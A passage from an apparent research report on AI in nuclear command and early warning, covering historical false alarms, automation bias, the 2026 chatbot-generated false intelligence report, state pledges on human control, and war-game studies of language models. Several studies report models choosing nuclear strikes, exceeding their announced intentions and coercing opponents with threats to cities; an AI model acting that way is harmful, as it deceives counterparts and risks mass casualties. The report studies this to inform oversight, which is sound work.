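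Perrow's main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light made it appear shut because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The variable `relay` in the toy detector has the same defect. He concluded that society should abandon both nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in Berkeley studied organizations that seemed to be exceptions, including air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. They found that people there practised constantly, kept backups for important equipment and studied their mistakes. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. These researchers, known as the high-reliability school, thought a well-run organization could operate dangerous technology with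 very few serious accidents.

The two schools disagree most clearly about backups. The high-reliability school sees them as a way to catch failures. Perrow, like Borning, thought they also create new ways to fail.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected these forces to fit high-reliability theory, since they were well funded and strictly disciplined and had never started a war by accident, but he changed his mind after studying the archives. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and the pilots assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his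 lights flashing.

Two days later an American spy plane strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it. Khrushchev then wrote to President Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Sagan also found a backup that could have caused the error it was meant to prevent. The Air Force kept a B-52 circling near the warning radar at Thule so that its crew could check whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time and detected a nuclear explosion at Thule.

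Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The high-reliability school could reply that a near miss is also a success, because somebody caught the error. Its members also said they had never claimed that any organization was free of failures. Sagan's cases show that safeguards failed in combinations nobody had planned for, and that some recoveries depended on luck as well as training, but they don't settle how likely a war was.

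### When trading programs reacted to one another

Automatic systems have amplified one another's actions in public at least once, on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to findings published that September by the staffs of the two federal agencies that regulate the markets, an investment firm started a program at 2.32 that afternoon to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to a stock index. It was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

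Fast trading programs at other firms bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the original program sold faster. It used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, although its own sales had produced part of that volume.

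The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange calculated that carrying out the waiting orders would push the price beyond a set limit, and it stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The safeguard's tiny model of consequences covered only that one price, but it was enough to halt the fall in the contracts. The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of those kept falling until they briefly traded for a cent. By about 3 o'clock most prices had recovered.

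The findings are good evidence that programs can amplify a shock even when each follows its rules, though people dispute how much the one large sale mattered. The exchange's owner said the sale was only a small part of the day's trading, and in 2016 a British trader pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with fake orders.

The comparison with nuclear forces fails in several ways. No operator can halt two nuclear arsenals the way one exchange could halt all trading in the contracts. Nobody can undo a nuclear explosion the way officials cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards. Falling prices also attract buyers, who push them back up, but nothing slows a rising alert as dependably. On the other hand, the trading programs acted in fractions of a second without human approval, while people still stand between warning and launch in the publicly known nuclear systems.

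### Could AI remove the delays?

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023) discusses flash escalation, in which autonomous weapons from two countries would respond to each other and links to nuclear decision systems would escalate the conflict. It gives two reasons to doubt this scenario. Nuclear powers have fought each other on a small scale without a nuclear war, and autonomous weapons would often operate where communications are poor, which would delay any signal to the nuclear forces.

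More recent work focuses less on a sudden chain of machine decisions and more on people having less time to decide. Kempkey and colleagues describe how a smaller war could become a war between great powers by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and the chance that attempts to calm the conflict fail. They expect AI to increase the pressure to escalate and make conflicts harder to calm. In their account, Cold War leaders could talk directly, had hours to decide, and recognized each other's nuclear red lines.

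The result is very sensitive to small changes in the last factor. As a hypothetical example, if leaders calm 95 percent of dangerous conflicts, the other 5 percent become great-power wars. If faster weapons reduce the leaders' success rate to 90 percent, the number of such wars doubles. Kempkey and colleagues give no such figures, and they allow that AI could also help leaders manage crises.

### What a trigger cannot foresee

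Suppose two hostile states each install the toy detector and point it at the other's missile fields. Sunlight on clouds produces five bright points in one detector's image, its relay closes, and hundreds of missiles take off. The other detector then counts hundreds of bright points, this time all from real rockets, and launches its own state's missiles. Each toy detector does nothing until it counts five bright points, then launches the whole arsenal, so there would be no series of rising alerts during which anybody could intervene.

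To avoid this, the first program would have needed to represent internally what the other side's sensors were about to show. Without a model of consequences, it cannot distinguish a response that looks like an attack from one that looks like a precaution. A program that only sent bombers into the air would have the same problem. It would kill nobody directly, but it could still start an exchange of alerts. An automatic response could even alarm a country that had nothing to do with the original warning, because American land-based missiles aimed at North Korea would fly over Russia.

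Designers can partly make up for this without giving the machine a model. They can build in a delay, or restrict the machine to precautions that the other side cannot see. But they have to choose these limits in advance, and a precaution that seems harmless in peacetime may seem threatening in a crisis.

People can consider how a particular move will look to the other side on a particular day. During the Berlin crisis of 1959, Canadian officials worried that an American exercise with nuclear weapons could prompt a Soviet attack (National Security Archive, 2021). In early November 1956, Eisenhower approved almost every precaution his military chiefs proposed, but he refused to let them send the bombers' refuelling tankers to forward bases. Later that month, State Department officials noted that Soviet intelligence might detect a flight of 72 bombers and react. The bombers flew anyway, and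 Maloney thinks the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to see them.

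## Can a human in the loop supply what the machine lacks?

If two countries each link missile detectors to automatic retaliation, the systems could destroy both countries because no person can stop to find out what is happening. The usual remedy is to put a human in the loop.

The person in the loop is supposed to add things that the detector cannot have. In 1960, somebody at NORAD could know that Khrushchev was in New York, though no sensor had registered it. A person also understands that a launch would kill millions of people and might bring more missiles back, while the program has no model of these consequences. And most people don't want to cause those deaths, so they should demand better evidence than five bright points.

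Armed forces have tried to remove this reluctance to launch from much of the chain of command. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to command Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. It needs crews who will obey a valid order without reconsidering it, so whether reluctance prevents a launch depends mostly on the President.

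Nobody knows how reluctant a president would be to launch. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation in which the user plays the president, learns that missiles are on their way, and has about 15 minutes to choose among retaliation plans, each with an estimate of the deaths. The Guardian reported in 2021 that about 90 percent of participants in an early trial chose a nuclear strike. They knew it was a simulation, and their advisers offered them a menu of strikes, so a real president might behave differently. The result is still some evidence that people can understand the consequences of a launch and order one anyway.

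### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when other evidence contradicts it, and to overlook problems that the aid doesn't report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid didn't report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

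*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent experiment, in which participants decided whether to fire a missile in a simulated task. They first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by drone strikes, and were urged to treat the task as real. They then saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it showed an enemy or an ally. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, most participants changed their minds. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers only about half the time.

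Deferring to the robot was not necessarily foolish. Somebody who is 70 percent sure of their answer about a half-remembered image should change it if the adviser is right more often than that. The participants' mistake was to assume the robot was competent, and nothing in the task let them find out that it wasn't. An officer who has never seen a warning system respond to a real attack is in a similar position.

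People do not always defer to machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The results suggest that a short introduction to an AI tool could make its users worse at catching its errors. However, the participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

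The officers who rejected the false missiles of June 1980 are another counterexample, but they had direct sensor data to compare with their screens.

### The airliner and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which used the ship's recorded data. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some said it was descending towards the ship.

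The mistake seems to have begun when an operator picked up a military code and attributed it to the airliner. The code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which civilian and military planes shared. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Fogarty concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

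In this case, what the crew knew apart from the sensor data made the error more likely. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The crew of the Vincennes also knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. This led them to distrust a correct track. Outside knowledge had helped in the earlier case, when Khrushchev's visit to New York led officers to distrust a false track. The Navy was investigating itself, and its published report did not disclose that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, a fact that became public in 1992. But the report's findings about the tracking data are credible because they count against the Navy's own crew.

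In the Patriot losses of 2003, the machine was wrong and people believed it. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment was not working, and the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

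Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American Navy F/A-18 that the system had also taken for a missile. After the first loss, commanders had kept launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer who saw what looked like an incoming missile ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The officer was in the loop but did not know that the system would fire without another human decision.

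The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the military had designed it for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot engaged enemy missiles only nine times, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. It misidentified three of those aircraft, including an F-16 that responded by firing at the radar and damaging it. That error rate was only about one flight in 14,000, but it still produced one false target for every three real ones. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

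Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that a person given only a few seconds should worry us as much as a machine. People are valuable in the loop because they can notice that something doesn't fit, ask somebody else and change their minds, but this takes time. Three minutes and 40 seconds were not enough for that on the Vincennes. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that picked out suspected Hamas members, even though it was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. Some of the magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts check targets independently.

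### A Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their sources said that the military prepared to intercept the ship, and that armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air.

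The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the fullest summary of how the error arose. An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the cargo was.

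Just before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding. Keating points out that nobody has explained what led them to discover the error. It could have been a routine check that would work again, or one sceptical officer who happened to be on duty.

The evidence comes from anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to CNN. One source said the report "almost started a war", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Whether it did depends on how China would have responded to the boarding, which nobody can know. The preparations are better supported. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship and two described the boarding party, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report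 (2026).

The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. Officers would presumably have questioned a chatbot's guess about a manifest if they had known it was one, but they received it in the format of reports they were used to trusting. In November 1979, a simulated attack similarly became convincing once it was on NORAD's live display. In both cases, the people who had to decide could not see where the information came from. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's error was also a human in the loop, whose job was to judge the evidence, and the AI made it easy to skip that.

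The military had far more time than it would have in a missile attack. A ship takes days to cross a sea, and officials could investigate the report while the aircraft were in the air. If the same false claim had concerned a missile 20 minutes from Washington, officials might not have examined it more closely.

### What have governments promised?

The idea of states publicly promising human control of nuclear weapons is fairly new. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that countries make such a promise. In the conversation published by ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire recalls that he suggested the same thing inside the government that year and Pentagon officials thought it was strange. He believes the commitment got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry".

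All five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have now made a statement of this kind, as have India and Pakistan. Most of the statements below come from Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Who | When | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | Political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever AI it uses |
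| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| United States | October 2022, repeated in May 2026 | Informing and executing the President's decisions |
| United States and China | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US Congress | Defence law for fiscal year 2025 | The execution of the President's decisions |
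| China | November 2025 | All relevant weapons systems |
| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement to play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |
| India | February and October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and wants every nuclear state to endorse it. The association lists no similar statement from Israel or North Korea.

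None of these is a treaty. The American law states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions, which is weaker than a ban. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official who took part in the ChinaTalk conversation, would not call the statement by Biden and Xi an agreement, because it was only the same sentence in each side's account of a meeting. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should make the decision.

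Governments also don't agree on what the terms for human control mean. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who must authorize each attack, from a human *on* the loop, who can stop an automatic attack but need not approve it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity on these and related terms. Russia has objected to putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. The objection is reasonable, but leaving the phrase out also leaves Russia free to decide for itself what counts as control.

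In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly then adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

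The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution on human control three years after promising such control, but the resolution covers much more than their pledge. It demands human "control and oversight" over whole command, control and communications systems, and treats this as a temporary measure until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, which these states are unwilling to schedule. Their vote shows that they reject a demand from other countries, but it doesn't show that they intend to automate launches.

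On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their declaration warned about AI in early-warning systems and in command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

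### Before the President decides

Little is publicly known about AI in the warning systems themselves. Agahi describes work by the defence company Northrop Grumman on machine-learning software for the US Space Force. To reduce false tracks, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project would decide whether to launch, and the public record doesn't show how far either has entered regular use.

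The Pentagon also plans to connect its nuclear and conventional networks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to let all the armed services share information and decide faster. The strategy relies on AI to organize and analyse incoming data, and one of its five priorities is integration with the nuclear command network. If that happens, an error by an AI system in a conventional war could reach nuclear commanders even if nobody has installed AI in the missile-warning system.

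Biden and Xi pledged that only a person may decide to launch nuclear weapons, but this does not ensure that the person can check the machine's warning. Suppose an AI system combines the infrared and radar data and reports with 98 percent confidence that an attack is under way. The President has six minutes to decide, no access to the raw data, and advisers who are looking at the same screen. If she orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the pledge requires. But she has added little knowledge from outside the system, and the 98 percent figure may have overcome her reluctance.

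The 2022 pledge by the three Western powers is broader because it covers "informing" decisions, so on a strict reading it requires human involvement in warning too. But an officer who glances at the AI's assessment and forwards it is also involved, so the pledge would allow the arrangement in which automation bias is most likely. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) raises a similar doubt about what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has made events move too fast for them to do without it.

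The value of human control also depends on how well people recognize false alarms. Someone who wrongly believed one false alarm in a hundred would start wars by mistake as often as an automatic trigger with a hundredth as many false alarms. In practice several people have to accept an alarm as real, which helps as long as they don't all rely on the same data.

### Reviews, time and tests

Some remedies are meant to make the person's judgement more useful. NTI wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Its 2022 *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* calls for the American review to include experts from outside the government and be overseen by Congress.

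Outsiders could find some of the flaws that insiders have stopped noticing. A reviewer in 1979 might have questioned the format of NORAD's filler messages before a faulty chip turned them into warnings. But reviewers' knowledge is limited too, and they might also overlook possibilities that the designers missed, such as radar echoes from the moon. NTI itself says that earlier reviews assumed systems behave mostly as designed and engineers can test them adequately. It adds that AI may make both assumptions false. Reviewers could still find out where AI is in use and who depends on it, which governments apparently don't fully know.

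More time would help with nearly every failure in this section. The Patriot crew's computer would probably have corrected itself, and the Vincennes crew would have had longer to notice that the airliner was climbing. NTI recommends changing policies to give the chain of command more time to check the evidence. Since 1998, India has sponsored a United Nations resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. A state can do this physically, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles, which would delay any nuclear launch by hours or days.

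The main objection is that missiles in silos would be easier to destroy before they could be used. In a crisis, both sides might also rush to put warheads back on their missiles, and each would see the other doing it. These problems are much less serious for a state with enough submarines at sea. For such a state, the extra time would improve a leader's judgement more than any rule about who launches the missiles.

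Another proposal is to let outsiders verify human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. These might require that officers see the raw sensor data, that a second team assess the data without seeing the AI's conclusion, and that nobody approve a launch before a minimum time has passed.

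The most direct test would be to send crews a false warning without telling them it is a test and count how many reject it. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, which keeps the screeners alert and shows how often they miss a real threat. For missile warning, the test would be dangerous because it would put a simulated attack on a working display, as happened by mistake in November 1979, and the other side might see the response. Crews could practise on separate equipment, but then they would probably know that the attack was not real.

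Verifying such safeguards in another country would be harder still. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement could show whether an officer judged the evidence or merely accepted a computer's output. A state under pressure also may not want to be checked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep its assurances, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent.

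### Would better sensing make up for it?

The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that it could prevent false alarms from reaching anyone. Agahi suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or detect patterns in a sensor's readings that indicate a fault. McGuire goes further and calls the idea of keeping AI out of the NC3 network altogether "profoundly wrong".

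This is a strong argument, because a false alarm that nobody receives cannot frighten a president. Officers would also have fewer events to examine and more time for each.

The danger depends on how many false alarms reach the leadership and how often leaders believe them. If *f* is the number of false alarms that reach the leadership in a year, and *b* is the fraction that leaders believe and act on, the expected number of mistaken launches that year is *f* × *b*. Suppose better software cuts false alarms from ten per decade to one. If leaders used to act on 1 percent of them and now act on 15 percent, because the system is almost never wrong, the risk rises by half.

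Some evidence suggests that *b* would rise. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which people flew a simulated aircraft while a computer monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. People caught 82 percent of the missed faults when the computer's reliability varied over time, but only 33 percent when it stayed the same. Nobody has measured the effect in a missile-warning centre, where the staff are specialists who work in teams and the error to catch would be a false alarm rather than a missed fault. Still, crews who have rarely seen a false alarm will have had little practice at recognizing one.

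Whether AI sensing would reduce the risk therefore depends partly on how it affects the people who use it. Officers can check a warning if the software flags sensors that may be faulty or shows which readings conflict, but if it combines everything into a single number, they can only accept or reject it. If that number wrongly indicated an attack, an officer would have no second source to contradict it, and would need either luck or more time than a missile's flight allows to catch the error.

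## Would a machine that represents the harm be safer?

A human in the loop is useful partly because people understand what a launch would do. Some machines now have at least part of that knowledge. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can describe firestorms, fallout and famine in detail. If the wired detector's only fault were that it has no model of consequences, replacing it with a language model should make the system safer.

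Researchers have tested this by giving language models the decision in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reports an early experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

### Payne's war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

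The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. They saw only descriptions of the actions, but the program gave each one a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Returning to the positions held before the crisis was 0, and a single nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or exceeded a given level.

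| Model | Limited nuclear use (450) | Threat to destroy cities (850) | Full nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) counts all of these as nuclear use, which may overstate it slightly, because two of the actions above 450 are only threats. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side. Payne adds that the models' responses expressed little horror at full nuclear war, although the models had received reminders of how devastating it would be.

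The rules partly explain these results. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it had been, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count deaths. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. GPT-5.2 wrote in one game that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)". The rules rewarded the kind of victory on points that Norbert Wiener had warned about.

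Some of the briefings also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. One told both sides that the enemy was about to strike first, and that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". In this scenario, Gemini chose full nuclear war on the fourth turn, the only time any model did so deliberately. Peiris (2026) writes in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* that the researchers did not instruct the models to escalate, but that claim is hard to reconcile with this briefing.

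GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of its games against other models. When the briefing set a deadline, it used nuclear weapons or threatened cities in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that its restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame that restraint. He cannot test this from outside OpenAI. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the story's.

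GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but in two games its actions led to one by accident. The simulation gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the escalation ladder. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into an attack on cities. In the other, it chose a final warning, one step below the top. Any accident at that level meant full nuclear war, so the warning carried at least a 5 percent chance of destroying the enemy's cities. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 distinguished carefully between soldiers and civilians, but it still chose actions that could kill both.

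Modelling consequences also made possible some dangerous behaviour that the wired detector is incapable of. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear moves begin, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, and its opponents failed to adapt. Gemini threatened to launch at its opponent's population centres unless the opponent stopped all operations. Such a threat works because the opponent fears those deaths, so Gemini was using its knowledge of the harm to coerce its opponent.

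### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) removed the scoring and the repeated turns. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were crises. In each crisis, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which state the model advised and whether extra sentences raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

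The models were much more restrained than Payne's. Each chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

Some of the difference from Payne's results may come from the number of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing each turn, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, at least one strike would occur in 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47 percent, of games. The actual figure was close to 95 percent, so the rules, the briefings and the way each side's moves provoked the other's probably account for much of the rest of the gap. An adviser that recommends a nuclear strike in only one of every 50 answers is still very dangerous if somebody acts on its advice every day.

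The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The wired detector, by contrast, produces the same output for the same image. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers chose a nuclear threat or strike when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

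A real adviser could ask for more information, consult allies or propose a conditional offer, but these models had to pick from a list. When the researchers repeated a sample of crisis prompts and added "None of the above", the models chose it 12 times out of 64. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. In an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models were sometimes more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China war game, but that game had no nuclear options.

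Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to calling such experiments war games. People design war games to study human judgement under pressure, and a game between language models provides evidence only about language models. They suggest that the models escalate because their training texts contain more about escalating than about backing down, but admit that nobody can be sure this is the reason. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, few writers have explained how to accept a defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

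Their objection is right about what the experiments can show about presidents. It matters less to whether a machine that models consequences is safer than one that doesn't, since that question is about machines. Even so, there was good reason for Payne's models to treat the war as a game, and people in war games also do things they would never do in office.

### Does the description guide the choice?

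In this report, a system that can describe the effects of a nuclear strike has a model of consequences only if it uses that information when it chooses what to do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides evidence that the same LLM may or may not do so, depending on how somebody asks.

Touchent gave nine models the last move of a ten-round contest between two invented countries, Alpha and Beta. The model advised Alpha, which had nuclear weapons ready to fire. Beta had none, so launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Touchent told the model in its instructions that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians, suffering or ethics. Each model played 30 times in each of four languages, from a losing, an even and a winning position. In the winning position, Alpha would win whether or not it launched.

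The percentages below show how often one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, launched.

| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Even | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

The model presumably had the same knowledge of nuclear war in both languages, but it was more likely to bring it up in Japanese. In one answer, it wrote that there was no reason to incur the "moral cost" of a launch. The English answers from the winning position followed a similar pattern. The model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its answer contained words such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent notes that this does not prove the words caused the restraint, since the model produces its reasoning and its decision together. He also chose the list of words after reading the answers.

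A further experiment suggests that the language of the reasoning matters more than the language of the question. Claude Sonnet had launched in 40 percent of runs when given the English version from the winning position. Touchent then gave it the same version with an instruction to do all its analysis in one language, and it launched in 93 percent of runs when that language was English and 37 percent when it was Japanese. More explicit reasoning about the decision did not make the model more cautious.

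Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, including GPT-5.2, which launched at least 93 percent of the time. The same model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and in Payne's it twice stopped short of choosing full nuclear war. Its knowledge of what nuclear weapons do cannot have changed much between the three studies, but the task did, including whether the enemy could retaliate and whether the model was supposed to win.

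For a more direct test, researchers could tell a model that a strike will kill nobody, a thousand people or ten million, and keep everything else the same, including the chance of winning. If the launch rate stayed the same, the deaths would not be affecting the choice, however vividly the model described them. The wired detector would fail this test too. The three studies varied the deadline, the language and the state, but not the number of deaths.

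If the model launched less often as the number of deaths rose, it would be responding to the harm, which the detector does not do, and it would probably be safer as a result. The benchmark gives some reason to expect this, since the models it tested chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear strikes. But the effect would also have to hold under a deadline, in another language and when the model is told to win.

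### Mistaking the real world for a test

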